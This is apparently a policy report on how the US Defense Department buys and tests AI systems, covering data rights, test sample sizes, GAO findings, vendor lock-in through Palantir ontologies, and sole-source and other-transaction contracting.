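The rule on sharing results lets program offices secure rights to test data at little cost by requiring the tests in the contract. If a noncommercial contract requires the supplier to run a test, the government gets unlimited rights in the resulting data, no matter who paid to develop the software. If the supplier runs the same test on its own initiative, the government may get only what the supplier chooses to disclose.

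The DFARS's *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights*, in the text that the 2026 memo replaced, told DOD planners to plan for the rights needed for required testing. For cloud and subscription software, it suggested access agreements instead of delivery of the source code. It also suggested escrow, in which a third party holds material such as the code and releases it under agreed conditions. Escrow is useful if the supplier goes bankrupt, but it doesn't help anyone test next month's update. The 2026 memo refers officials to separate guidance on such planning. Tradewind's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist from DOD's program for buying AI, includes "access for model auditing" among the matters to settle with a vendor.

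### How many cases a test takes

Suppose the military wants to be 95 percent confident that a model mislabels fewer than 2 percent of vehicles. If the true error rate were exactly 2 percent, the chance of getting one case right would be 0.98, and the chance of getting n independent cases right in a row would be 0.98 to the power n. The evaluator wants enough cases that such a run would happen by luck no more than 5 percent of the time:

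0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

The evaluator therefore needs 149 cases, and the model has to get all of them right. The cases must be independent, so 149 frames of the same truck would not qualify. They must also resemble the cases the model will encounter in use.

If the supplier updates the model every month and the evaluator tests each version on 149 fresh cases, the evaluator needs 1,788 labeled cases a year. At ten minutes per label, this is about 300 hours of work, which the military could easily staff for an important system. Getting access to every new version on time may well be harder than labeling the cases.

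New test cases matter because a hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier may be able to see each test image and train the next version on it. Rerunning old cases is still an easy way for the evaluator to spot what an update has broken, but a perfect score on them is much weaker evidence than a perfect score on new ones.

This is close to the smallest test worth running, for a few reasons:

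- A good model will often fail it. If the true error rate is 1 percent, half the limit, the chance of 149 correct answers in a row is only about 22 percent. Allowing one error raises the number of cases to 236.
- Stricter standards need many more cases. To show that the error rate is below 0.1 percent, the evaluator needs 2,995 cases with no errors, or 35,940 a year with monthly updates.
- An average can hide a serious weakness. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow. Testing four kinds of weather separately would take 596 cases for each version.

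A one-time acceptance test gives little assurance about a service that keeps changing. If a model passes in January and the supplier updates it in February, the January test doesn't cover the February version. The old result is still weak evidence, because most updates probably leave most behavior unchanged, but only the supplier knows how much the model changed. Monthly updates are plausible, given Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.

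### What happened in five weapon programs

The best recent evidence on how DOD manages data rights comes from older kinds of equipment than AI. Between March 2024 and September 2025, GAO reviewed the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. It read planning documents and contracts and interviewed program officials and maintenance staff. GAO chose systems that already had reported data-rights problems, so the review can show how such problems arise but not how common they are.

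DOD requires each program to have an intellectual property strategy, a plan for the data and rights it will need over the life of the system. Four of the five programs had one, but none of the four strategies included every element DOD requires. GAO recommended a strategy for the F-35 in 2014, and the program released it in July 2025.

The programs also struggled to check the data they had bought. The contract to add the Stryker's gun produced at least 1,274 items, and Stryker officials weren't sure whether anyone had reviewed everything the program received. Staff on the submarine program said they didn't check all the markings that restrict who may use the data.

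The F/A-18 program had a better system, in which two people sampled 5 percent of each data delivery and sent the whole delivery back if they found an error. They rejected 80 percent of deliveries because the contractor had marked the data improperly. If other contractors are similar, programs that don't check are probably accepting restrictions they could have refused.

A program can also lose track of rights it already has. The Air Force built a tool to search old contracts, which helped the F-15 program discover that the government had full rights to a troublesome part. By February 2025 program offices could no longer use the tool, which had run short of funding because no single program wanted to pay for something that benefited all of them.

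All five programs depended on sole-source contracts for maintenance. F/A-18 maintainers had tried for over a decade to buy the data rights to a radio-frequency cable that only one company could make, and resorted to taking cables from grounded aircraft. When a crane's hydraulic motor broke on a Littoral Combat Ship, the repair contractor would not finish the job without the original manufacturer present. The Navy waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick.

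GAO attributes this dependence mainly to the rights and data the programs had failed to buy, and partly to an ambiguous law. The law gives the government unlimited rights in data needed for maintenance but not in detailed manufacturing data, and some data are both. DOD's survey of more than 200 programs supports GAO's explanation, since respondents said most justifications for sole-source contracts rested on inadequate technical data, software or license rights. These officials had to explain why they held no competition, and they may have found it easier to blame missing data than poor planning. But the two explanations overlap, since poor planning is one reason the data were missing.

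The DoD Inspector General (2025) found a similar weakness in the Air Force, which had no reasonable assurance that it had obtained the rights it intended in the programs reviewed. DoD accepted GAO's recommendations and promised to set up a process by September 2026 for sharing lessons between programs.

### From spare parts to models

The advantage of asking for data rights before awarding a contract applies fairly directly to AI, and officials working on Maven also had trouble with data rights. The problem of checking what vendors deliver applies too, because an unread training-data summary, like an unread engineering drawing, does little to protect the military.

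The F-35 is the closest parallel to a hosted model. Program staff told GAO that the data they receive are often out of date on delivery, so the program pays for access to the contractor's systems to see current data. A military that uses a hosted model similarly pays for access to the product itself, which stays on the contractor's systems.

Poor data rights should do less damage to AI testing than to hardware maintenance, provided that the military can query the model. A mechanic needs a cable's design to make one, but a tester can learn a lot about a model just by giving it images and counting the mistakes. GAO's evidence is about cost and delay in repairs, and it doesn't show that any program skipped a safety test because it lacked data rights.

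Full disclosure also achieves less with AI than with hardware. A competent manufacturer can duplicate a part from complete technical data without the original designer's help. The military can run a model if it has the complete weights, but they don't show why the model confuses two vehicles, and retraining it takes data, computing power and scarce staff. Documentation of a model may also be obsolete after the next update, whereas a drawing of a cable is good for as long as the aircraft flies.

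Finally, the Navy could take cables from grounded aircraft, but a squadron can't salvage a hosted model that the supplier has withdrawn.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's experience in 2022

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, asked AI suppliers for safety information before the current boom in language models. In 2021 it published guidelines with worksheets for planning, development and deployment, covering topics such as possible harms, performance metrics and plans for handling errors. Eleven vendors building prototypes tried the guidelines in 2022, and DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes the trial.

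Some vendors' first answers were too short for DIU to assess whether the program complied. Some of the omissions may have come from vague instructions. DIU did not accuse anyone of hiding information, and it recommended telling vendors at the start how much detail it wanted, suggesting two to six hours of work per worksheet. However, most vendors that reached the deployment stage were slow or hesitant to explain how they ran and updated their models unless the government had specifically required it.

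Monitoring after deployment was worse. In many cases DOD lacked both the staff and the tools to monitor how a vendor's system performed, so it depended on vendors to monitor their own systems. Its customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defense enterprise had yet audited an AI system in use.

The review is short, gives few counts, and evaluates DIU's own program. It covers prototypes, which the military can abandon fairly easily, so lock-in is not an obvious explanation for the thin answers. Unclear requests, small budgets and a shortage of experts would explain most of them. Even a military with plenty of leverage could have the same problems if it didn't specify or pay for what it wanted. DIU's main procurement advice was to include this work in the initial statement of work so that vendors could plan and price it.

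### Suppliers' reasons for withholding access

Suppliers have some good reasons to limit access, such as protecting trade secrets. A vendor in the DIU trial was reluctant to describe how it checked for unintended bias because it thought the answer would reveal commercially sensitive information about its algorithm. DIU promised to keep the answer confidential and to ask permission before sharing it, unless the law required disclosure. It also explained that it didn't need source code, only a description of the metrics the vendor used. These assurances resolved all of the vendor's concerns.

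This is only one case, but intellectual property concerns like this seem solvable for most tests. Someone who sees a model's answers to 149 pictures learns very little about how to build it. DOD's standard nondisclosure agreement also requires the recipient to destroy the data by a set date and lets the supplier sue the recipient directly for a breach.

Confidentiality agreements protect the supplier less well when the evaluator needs weights or training data. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole product, and an engineer who has studied a company's training methods will still know them after moving to a rival. The supplier could reduce this risk by having evaluators work on its own premises or on a secure government network, where they can't take copies out.

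Security is another reason to restrict access. A list of the camouflage patterns that fool a target detector would be very useful to an enemy, and each additional person with access to a model could leak it. Using testers with security clearances mostly addresses this risk, and the military already keeps many weapons tests secret. Withholding access from the customer can also make a system less secure. Toh and Ayoub describe a September 2025 Army memo that reported "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The memo attributed these to the system's "black box" nature, which prevented the Army from controlling what users could see or do. The Army says it mitigated the problems immediately.

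Suppliers also object that they built the product with their own money. In its 2023 rulemaking on planning for software rights, the Department of Defense (DOD) recorded arguments from several companies and other respondents that applying the rules to commercial software would make it less available and deter new contractors. DOD applied the rules to commercial software anyway, but kept the principle that suppliers give up extra rights only by agreement.

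Confidential testing doesn't fully answer this objection, because the supplier's complaint is about payment and control. The supplier has a strong case if the military wants source code that would let a rival take over the work. Its case against a test is much weaker, because the supplier still owns everything it owned before. The military can pay for any staff time the test takes.

A supplier may fear a bad test result most, and confidentiality can hide that result from officials who need it. If only one program office may see the results, another office can buy the same model without knowing that it failed. Toh and Ayoub report that law-enforcement and intelligence vendors have used intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to make agencies withhold information about their technology. A better agreement would keep the supplier's methods secret but let the government share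 error rates with other agencies, auditors and Congress.

DIU wanted companies to be able to disclose weaknesses without legal or contractual penalties. Companies would probably answer more honestly under such terms, but a military that gives up every penalty cannot make a supplier fix the weaknesses it discloses. The military could promise not to punish disclosure and still withhold payment if the supplier leaves the problem unfixed.

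## Proprietary ontologies in military platforms

DOD can own all the data in a platform and still depend on the supplier's definitions to interpret it. An ontology is a set of such definitions. Suppose a spreadsheet contains the row "4471, MF, 2023-05-02". The analyst who typed it knows that 4471 is a building, that MF means military facility, and that the date is when someone last checked this. Software can't do much with the row until somebody defines what each entry stands for.

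Definitions matter more when a platform combines many sources, because somebody has to decide whether "barracks" in one database means the same as "facility, mil." in another.

### Palantir's version

A basic ontology describes what exists, while Palantir's also covers what users can do about it. Palantir's *The Ontology system* describes the ontology as joining data, logic, actions and security. Palantir mentions target selection as a military use, so a small hypothetical targeting system is a fair illustration.

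The data consist of objects, such as buildings. Each building has properties, including its category and the date someone last verified it. It also has links to other objects, such as the satellite images that show it.

Palantir compares the objects in its ontology to nouns and the actions to verbs. For example, the action "nominate as target" adds a building to a list that a commander reviews. Actions can also change records in other systems connected to the platform.

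The logic is the rule or calculation behind an action. Here the rule might be that officers can nominate a building only if its category is "military facility". Logic can also be a machine-learning model or a function that calls a language model.

Security settings determine what each user can see and do. Imagery analysts might be allowed to update the verification date, while only targeting officers can nominate targets.

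In a hypothetical military platform, when an officer clicks "nominate as target" on a building, the software checks the officer's permission, applies the relevant rule, and adds the building to the target list. Actions in Palantir's software have much the same structure. knuckles-team's *Ontologies Overview*, a third-party summary of Palantir's documentation, lists their inputs, submission conditions, and side effects such as notifications.

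Language models use the same definitions. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform lets a model query the objects under the same permissions as a human analyst, according to Computer Weekly's July 2026 article *Palantir*. If DOD replaces the model, the new one therefore starts with the same definition of a military facility, including any mistake in it.

### What leaves with the data

Palantir's public documentation gives a reasonable idea of what DOD could easily move from this targeting system to a rival's platform. It covers Foundry, the company's general data platform, and the military's installation may differ.

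The rows of data are the easiest part to move. Palantir lists export tools, programming interfaces, and a connection that works like Amazon's widely used S3 storage service. DOD could load the exported building numbers, categories and dates into almost any database.

Users can also export the definitions as a file in JSON, a common text format, according to Palantir's *Export, edit, and import an Ontology*. Palantir warns users not to depend on the file's structure because it may change, so a rival that wrote software to read the file might have to keep updating it.

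Translating a Palantir ontology file into an open standard only partly works. In *Is there a native RDF or OWL export for the Ontology?*, a post on Palantir's user forum, a developer describes a converter for this. It translated 11 of Palantir's 22 property types directly, but 7 had no counterpart in any published standard. Those 11 presumably include ordinary types such as text and dates. If a targeting ontology uses mostly those, much less than a third of it would be hard to translate.

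| Part of the example | What Palantir's documentation offers | What DOD may have to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Rows (4471, MF, the date) | Exports, programming interfaces and an S3-compatible connection | Very little |
| Definitions of "building" and "last verified" | Export as a JSON file, whose structure may change | Property types that have no standard counterpart |
| Links from buildings to images | Link types, which form part of the ontology's definitions | The individual connections, unless the rows include image numbers |
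| The rule about military facilities | Functions that customers can write in Python or TypeScript | Any code that relies on Palantir's own tools |
| Permissions | Controls that work inside the platform | Each restriction, plus tests that it works |
| The workflow around "nominate as target" | A toolkit for building applications on the ontology | Each application that uses the toolkit |
| Edit history | Audit systems inside the platform | A usable record of past changes, unless the contract requires Palantir to deliver one |

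DOD shouldn't assume that a file of definitions also contains permissions, workflows or edit history. After a mistaken strike, investigators would want the edit history to see who had labeled the target a military facility, and when.

According to Computer Weekly, a customer leaving Palantir similarly has to reconstruct the model of its organization, map every relationship again, and rebuild every application that depended on them. Tom Bartlett, who led a team of about 150 engineers building products on Palantir's platform for England's National Health Service, told the magazine that Palantir's objects contain rules, links and security controls as well as data. These controls also apply to any new object that users derive from an old one. Engineers who rebuilt the system elsewhere would have to reproduce this behavior or risk exposing classified information.

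Bartlett was explaining why he thinks the product is better than its rivals, and he could well be right. The platform's close integration makes it useful but also expensive to leave. Computer Weekly found that other companies sell each of the components, though none combines them all as Palantir does. Tony Lock, an industry analyst, told the magazine that the challenges of migration are nearly always the same, whatever product the customer is leaving. An ontology probably adds to the cost of migration because it connects so many parts of a system, but a military that built everything on another company's database would also have a lot to rebuild.

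### An outdated military facility

Suppose building 4471 was a barracks in 2023 and has since become a school. Its category is still "military facility", so the rule lets an officer nominate it. The commander may notice the mistake in the linked images, but only if they are recent and someone examines them carefully.

Evaluators who can't see the definition could still detect a problem by adding test buildings with verification dates 30, 90 and 400 days old to a copy of the system and trying to nominate each one. If the platform accepts all three, it has no effective limit on old classifications.

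But they would not know why. Perhaps nobody wrote a rule about age. Perhaps the rule uses the date when the platform last copied the record from another database, which is always recent. Or perhaps someone exempted certain users during an exercise and forgot to remove the exemption. Each cause needs a different repair, and an evaluator who could read the definition and its edit history would probably find the cause quickly.

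The simplest fix is to require that someone has verified the building within, say, 90 days. DOD can add this condition itself if it can edit the definition. If only the supplier can edit it, DOD has to request the change, possibly pay for it, and wait, and it has little leverage if the supplier declines.

Some hypothetical numbers show how much such a condition could achieve. Suppose 2 percent of buildings change their use each year, and the database has 10,000 entries that are all three years old. The share that is out of date is

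1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 5.9 percent,

or about 590 buildings. If every entry were at most 90 days old, the share would be no more than

1 − 0.98^(90/365) ≈ 0.5 percent,

or about 50 buildings. Checking the whole database every 90 days would take about 111 checks a day. But DOD could get most of the benefit much more cheaply by requiring a check only when an officer tries to nominate a building with an old date.

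### Kamien's argument

*The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* (Kamien, 2026) also includes the example of a building that has become a school. David Kamien, who wrote the essay, is the founder and CEO of Mind-Alliance Systems, which sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients. He discloses an interest in how defense contracting turns out, and the reforms he proposes could create work for companies like his.

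Kamien argues that contractors own the ontologies, or definitions, inside military command platforms and can change them without notice. These definitions determine what the platform flags as a threat or a crisis. Officers put the platform's categories into briefings, and over time the categories start to work like official doctrine, although no doctrine specialist has approved them. He says that, in his experience, most senior leaders assume the categories already follow published doctrine, and few have seen the ontology.

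He also thinks AI is making the problem worse. Suppose an engineer asks an AI coding assistant to tidy up a program, and it merges "barracks" and "former barracks" because the code treats them alike. The program may still run, but officers could now nominate buildings that soldiers left years ago.

Kamien's main remedy is to keep the definitions separate from the software that uses them, so that the military can change platforms without losing its concepts. A "Joint Ontology Board" of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars would approve definitions and require a record of every change. Categories such as "military facility" would carry an expiry date, after which someone would have to verify the building again before using it in an operational decision. He accepts that the military may have to live with some lock-in on the platforms themselves.

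The argument is plausible, but Kamien supports it mostly with experience and hypothetical examples. He names no case in which a supplier changed a military definition without permission or refused to change one when asked. His essay is therefore better evidence of how a supplier's control could weaken safety than of how often it does.

### Why open interfaces may not be enough

DOD usually responds to this kind of lock-in with the modular open systems approach. The buyer divides a system into parts that connect through published interfaces, so that it can replace one part without rebuilding the others. In the targeting example, DOD might replace the program that displays images and keep everything else.

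The law now requires this approach for major defense acquisition programs. Kamien summarizes its main requirements as modular designs, open interface standards and machine-readable descriptions of the interfaces. The law also gives the government stronger data rights, to prevent lock-in to the supplier of a single component. A directive from the military services requires the approach in all new acquisition programs, according to a Modern War Institute essay by Ryan McLean, an Air Force Reserve major who led the Maven program as it spread to the combatant commands.

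Two systems can meet these requirements and still define the same word differently. Suppose one system counts a tank battalion as ready if at least 80 percent of its tanks work, and another counts it as ready if it can deploy within 72 hours. A battalion has 45 of its 50 tanks working, but its ammunition won't arrive for five days. The first system reports "ready: yes" and the second "ready: no". Both messages have the correct format, and any other system can receive them. A commander who adds the two systems' counts of ready battalions gets a total with no clear meaning.

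Kamien concludes that open interfaces leave the definitions with the suppliers. That is true of the requirements he lists, but DOD could write an interface standard that also covers what terms mean. It could define "ready", or require each system to send the underlying facts (45 working tanks, five days until the ammunition arrives) and let the recipient decide whether the unit is ready. Someone in the government would have to settle the definition first, and no single program office is responsible for a word that many programs use.

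Congress may strengthen the approach. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the House version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would require DOD to create digital repositories for designs and related materials from modular programs. This would help with definitions only if the repositories included them. Both chambers would also make government purpose rights the default, so DOD could show the material to rival bidders. However, the Senate version would apply that default only to noncommercial products, so it would probably not cover platforms that DOD buys as commercial items, as it has bought Maven licenses.

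### Who writes the definitions

Palantir's customers can write definitions themselves, which is a good reply to part of Kamien's argument. Palantir's *Ontology Manager* describes a tool that lets users create object types and define actions. A user with the right permissions could probably add a "last verified" property to buildings without waiting for Palantir's engineers.

Some soldiers already seem to be doing this kind of work. An unofficial March 2026 draft under the name of the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), a US Army group for Europe and Africa, gives rules for designing ontologies in Foundry. A single system must issue the identification numbers for each type of object, and the team must audit every decision to merge two records. If the draft is genuine, at least one command is thinking carefully about problems that Kamien says the military has left to contractors.

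DOD has also sought definitions from companies other than Palantir. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Issues Inaugural Industry Challenge to Develop Data Ontology for Enterprise Workflows* describes a request for industry to develop a global logistics ontology for Maven. Palantir therefore may not have written every definition in Maven, even though the platform runs on its software.

DOD can own a platform's data and interfaces, as the Marine Corps says it does for Maven, without controlling the definitions. Kamien suggests that an organization ask whether its ontology matches its own understanding of its field, whether the platform represents the data faithfully, whether staff can tell in real time when events no longer fit the ontology, and whether they can change it at will. The last question matters most for safety testing. A program that can change its ontology at will can correct the definition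 of a military facility without threatening to leave the vendor, though leaving may still be very expensive.

Palantir's published interfaces let other companies build applications, such as logistics tools, on the ontology's definitions, so DOD doesn't have to buy every application from Palantir. This gives DOD more choice while it uses the platform, but it would have to rebuild every application that relies on Palantir's toolkit if it left.

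The interfaces may also work better for reading definitions than for writing them. In *Implementing Infrastructure-as-Code (IaC) for ontology management in Palantir Foundry*, an undated forum post, a developer wanted to create an ontology with outside tools and upload it, but found that one of the main interfaces was read-only. Importing a JSON file is a partial workaround. A customer that kept its master definitions outside the platform, as Kamien recommends, would want a more dependable way to load them.

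### One shared ontology or many

A single commercial ontology might still be better than dozens of government ones that don't match. A 2023 workshop on digital engineering found that much of the ontology work in one DOD organization was not widely known in the others (SERC, *Information Models and Ontologies to Enable DE Research Workshop Report 2023*, 2023). McLean likewise says from experience that a software engineer at Fort Bragg and a data officer at Indo-Pacific Command often solve the same problem separately, because neither can easily find out what the other has built.

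The problem extends to how people talk about AI. In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) call for a common vocabulary across the services and agencies. Maven already serves most of the combatant commands, so it could provide shared definitions much sooner than a committee would.

Sharing definitions across commands has mixed effects on safety. If every command used the same definition of a military facility, one correction would protect all of them, and evaluators could test that definition once instead of a dozen times. But a mistake would also affect every command. Kamien wants shared definitions too, but he disagrees with the commercial approach about who should own them. DOD could adopt a supplier's ontology and negotiate the right to inspect, change and keep it.

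These rights will do little good if nobody uses them. McLean, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a program he led, writes that DOD has shelved objective assessment of how these technologies affect missions in order to move faster. He adds that DOD's operational testing suits hardware programs that take years, not commercial software that companies update monthly.

### Government-owned definitions

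DOD has been trying to create its own machine-readable definitions for more than a decade. *Joint Doctrine Ontology* (Morosoff, Rudnicki and colleagues, 2015) described a project to build them from the department's official dictionary, which then had 2,803 terms from about 81 doctrine publications. The team planned to update the ontology whenever doctrine changed. Software could then check the definitions for contradictions, and engineers at every company could start from the same terms.

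The dictionary needed corrections first. For example, it defined an "operational area" as "an overarching term" for certain geographic areas. A human reader understands that an operational area is a place, but software that took the definition literally would classify it as a term.

Morosoff and colleagues also thought that DOD's rules on connecting its systems were too weak. Under one instruction, DOD organizations had to make their systems work together "to the maximum extent practicable", but Morosoff and colleagues objected that every system meets this standard by definition. DOD required doctrine writers to consider whether computer systems could work together, but it didn't require the systems to follow doctrine.

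Kamien calls the Joint Doctrine Ontology a proof of concept that showed that the approach could work and why it is hard. Software needs exact definitions where doctrine leaves room for human judgment. For example, a doctrine publication can tell commanders to use recent information, but a targeting platform needs a limit in days. If the government doesn't set a limit, such as 90 days, a supplier's engineer has to choose one or leave it out.

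Later efforts started from more general definitions. Gambini (2024) reported for the University at Buffalo that data chiefs from DOD and the intelligence agencies agreed in February 2024 to use the Basic Formal Ontology and the Common Core Ontologies as baseline standards. The Basic Formal Ontology supplies very broad categories, such as objects and processes, and the Common Core Ontologies add more specific ones. Barry Smith, a philosopher at the university who leads work on the Basic Formal Ontology, also helped write the Joint Doctrine Ontology paper.

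The Common Core Ontologies have been open source since 2017, and developers have refined them over hundreds of projects, according to a presentation at GSAW (2024), a workshop on satellite ground systems. DOD can use open definitions without a supplier's permission and move them to a new platform. But it still has to write the detailed rules for tasks such as targeting and get its suppliers to build on the definitions.

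DOD has also tried to separate its data from its applications. According to Defense Daily, the government owns the data and the infrastructure that holds them under Open DAGIR, a program that began in May 2024, and buys licenses for applications such as Maven. If the ontology's definitions are in the government-owned part, DOD could replace an application and keep them. McLean writes that the program supplies ontologies to many separate applications, and that the company Technergetics has put government-owned ontology tools on operational networks. DOD therefore has some alternatives to Palantir, though it isn't clear that they could take over Maven's work.

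Other efforts overlap with these. In March 2024 DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) circulated a draft plan for a standard vocabulary, *Moving to a Canonical Controlled Vocabulary Model* (2024). By July 2025, according to MeriTalk, the department was also developing a "data dictionary" that it planned to pilot at the end of that year. The number of projects is some evidence that suppliers are not the main obstacle. DOD has found it hard to agree on its own definitions, and would even if every supplier cooperated fully.

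### The working group under section 1504

Congress tried to coordinate data ontologies across the Defense Department in the fiscal 2026 defense act. Section 1504 establishes a Data Ontology Governance Working Group to make data easier to combine, improve information sharing and support better decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its purposes don't include safety testing, so the group could agree on a definition of "military facility" without requiring anyone to recheck that a site recorded as one meets it.

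DOD had tried something similar in April 2023, when the data chiefs of DOD and the intelligence agencies signed terms of reference for a joint ontology working group, according to another presentation at GSAW (2024). The plans included a shared repository, rules for submitting ontologies to it, and a process for resolving discrepancies. Unlike the earlier group, the new one has a basis in statute, which should make it harder for DOD to abandon quietly.

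Public progress has been slow. Kamien wrote in March 2026 that the new framework was still "nascent" and did not yet cover the command platforms that most needed it. As of early December 2026, the working group does not appear to have published any definitions or standards, though it may have done work that DOD hasn't released.

The office responsible for Maven has become harder to follow from outside. After President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the office's website named only two leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing the Maven program, and an anonymous source said that the director DOD had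 announced in August no longer held the job. Any standard the working group writes will need someone in charge of Maven to apply it, though the uncertainty about Maven's leadership doesn't show that the group has stalled.

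## Sole-source awards, other transactions and enterprise agreements

The best time to ask for the right to test a model or correct a platform's definitions is while other companies are still bidding, but often there are no other bidders. In fiscal 2025 federal agencies committed about $278 billion without full and open competition, or 35 percent of their contract spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026). The share has stayed between 31 and 38 percent since fiscal 2015, before the military became interested in language models.

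### When an agency may skip competition

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 makes open competition the default for federal contracts, which means that any responsible supplier may make an offer. The act has seven exceptions:

- Only one responsible supplier can meet the need.
- The need is unusually urgent, and waiting would seriously injure the government.
- The government wants to keep a manufacturer or research capability available, or needs an expert for a legal dispute.
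- An international agreement, or a foreign government that is paying for the purchase, rules out competition.
- Another statute authorizes or requires a particular source.
- Disclosing the need would compromise national security.
- The head of the agency decides that the public interest requires it, and notifies Congress at least 30 days before the award.

The national security exception is narrower than it sounds, and an AI program does not qualify just because it is classified. The State Department used the exception to book hotel rooms in Kyiv because advertising for them could have endangered the travelers.

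The single-supplier exception covers about 73 percent of the money that agencies commit under the seven exceptions. It is also the most relevant to lock-in, because it extends to follow-on contracts for highly specialized equipment and, at DOD, services. The statute lets DOD treat the original supplier as the only source if switching to another would duplicate substantial costs that competition wouldn't recover, or would cause unacceptable delay. High switching costs are therefore a legal reason not to hold a competition, and a program that lets them build up has a stronger case for each new award to the same company.

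Many purchases need no exception because the act doesn't apply to them. These include OTAs, changes within the scope of an existing contract, and orders under several common types of contract. For example, if the Army signs a contract that lets it order any of one company's products for ten years, a command that orders licenses in year six doesn't have to invite offers from anyone else.

### What a written justification must show

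An official who uses one of the exceptions usually has to justify it in writing before the award, or afterward if the need is urgent. The Congressional Research Service lists six required elements:

1. what the agency needs
2. which exception applies, and why
3. a finding that the expected cost is fair and reasonable
4. the market research, or the reason for doing none
5. the companies that expressed interest in writing
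6. any steps the agency may take to remove barriers to competition before the next purchase

None of these elements is about safety. The official has to find that the price is reasonable, but not that the supplier has agreed to independent testing. The sixth element could help indirectly, since an agency that buys better data rights now will have more leverage next time.

According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026), the technical staff and the people who set the requirements should supply the facts in a justification. They know the system best, but they would also have to deal with the disruption of changing vendors. A senior procurement executive must approve the justification for DOD contracts above $150 million. Agencies must normally publish justifications within 14 days of the award.

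Companies that lose the chance to bid can protest to the agency, to GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims. In one case the Labor Department gave rivals eight days to show that they could run a job-training center in Kentucky, but awarded the contract to the incumbent the day after publishing the notice. GAO sustained the protest. The Trump administration's rewrite of the purchasing rules has since dropped this exception's provision telling agencies to consider such replies, although separate rules on publicizing contracts remain.

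Bid protests give rival vendors a financial reason to read these documents closely. But rivals protest because they wanted the business, so nobody is likely to protest that a sole-source contract lacks a testing clause.

### From prototype to production without a second competition

An other transaction agreement (OTA) can lead to a large noncompetitive award even if it began with a competition. For example, the Army could hold a competition for software that finds vehicles in drone video, then give the winner a large award without holding another.

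1. The Army asks companies for prototypes. The law requires one of four conditions, which companies most often meet by including a "nontraditional" defense contractor that does a significant share of the work.
2. It chooses one or more companies competitively. The 1984 act doesn't apply, so it can design its own contest, for example with oral presentations instead of long written proposals.
3. The two sides negotiate an agreement. It describes what the prototype must do and provides for possible production work.
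4. The company builds the prototype, and the Army decides whether it has succeeded.
5. The Army may then give that company the production work without another competition, through a second OTA or a standard contract.

If the prototype is worth $5 million and production is worth $200 million, companies would compete only for the $5 million agreement. They would know that a bigger award might follow, so they would have reason to offer good terms, but the Army would have to ask for those terms at the beginning.

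Safety depends heavily on how step 3 defines success. If the prototype only has to find 90 percent of vehicles during one sunny exercise, the company can qualify for production before anyone has tried the software in snow. If the prototype has to pass a test on unseen images every month for six months, the company cannot get the $200 million until it has passed them all. Used this way, an OTA could be better for safety than a standard competition based on written proposals, because the military can test a working product before it commits.

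The military can also keep its leverage longer by paying for several prototypes. In September 2023 the Space Force gave OTAs to four teams to develop command software for missile-warning satellites, and it plans to make the production award in 2028, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Until then, each team has reason to cooperate with testers.

The Army used this route for Microsoft's augmented-reality headset, whose missing test metrics the inspector general criticized. The Army gave the company a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion. After technical problems and delays, it reduced the program and planned a new competition. It had obligated, or legally committed, about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

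### GAO's review of OTAs

GAO analyzed DOD's spending records for fiscal 2021 through 2024. It also read planning documents and interviewed officials from 18 weapon programs that had used prototype OTAs. Twelve were Army air-defense, missile and artillery programs, and six were space programs. GAO didn't choose them to be representative, and few resemble the purchase of a language model subscription, so the review is more useful for understanding how OTAs work than how DOD buys AI.

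DOD's annual spending through OTAs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to nearly $17 billion in 2021 and over $18 billion in 2024. About 90 percent of the money from 2021 through 2024 went to prototypes. OTAs will probably matter more for AI because in March 2025 Hegseth made them a default way to buy software.

DOD couldn't tell GAO how often prototypes led to production. For fiscal 2023, it had reported 48 standard production contracts that grew out of prototype OTAs, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts and most of the rest were OTAs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form they sent around. DOD agreed to track these contracts systematically. It would need to do so before it could compare the performance of systems bought in different ways.

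Contracting officials told GAO that they often see less of the supplier's costs under OTAs. One official who had signed a production OTA thought the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract.

Some OTAs also let either side withdraw, whereas under a standard contract generally only the government can. A supplier with that right can answer a locked-in buyer's demand for testing by credibly threatening to take away a system that troops rely on.

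Many programs seem to have taken these risks seriously. Ten of the 18 had moved or planned to move to standard contracts before production, and only two planned to use the noncompetitive follow-on route. Two others planned to rely on prototype OTAs alone, and four were undecided. However, officials thought production OTAs suited commercial products better than complicated new weapons, so programs may be less cautious when buying AI software.

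The terms of an OTA also depend heavily on the experience of the officials who write it. An expert can ask for far more than a standard contract would include, but an inexperienced official may not think to ask for logs or a fixed model version. One part of DOD turned down some requests for production OTAs because it had too few experienced officials.

DOD has also used OTAs for work that looks little like prototyping. *The Pentagon awarded $350M to a firm tied to a senior DOD official* (Davis and Faturechi, 2026) describes a $281 million consulting deal that DOD set up as an OTA without competition. The deal did not involve AI, but it suggests that the limits on OTAs are fairly loose.

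### Seeing the supplier's costs

The government checks a price mainly by comparing rival offers or by examining the supplier's costs. When there are no rival offers, the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 may require the supplier to disclose certified cost data, including labor costs and recent invoices. The government can reduce the price if the data turn out to be wrong.

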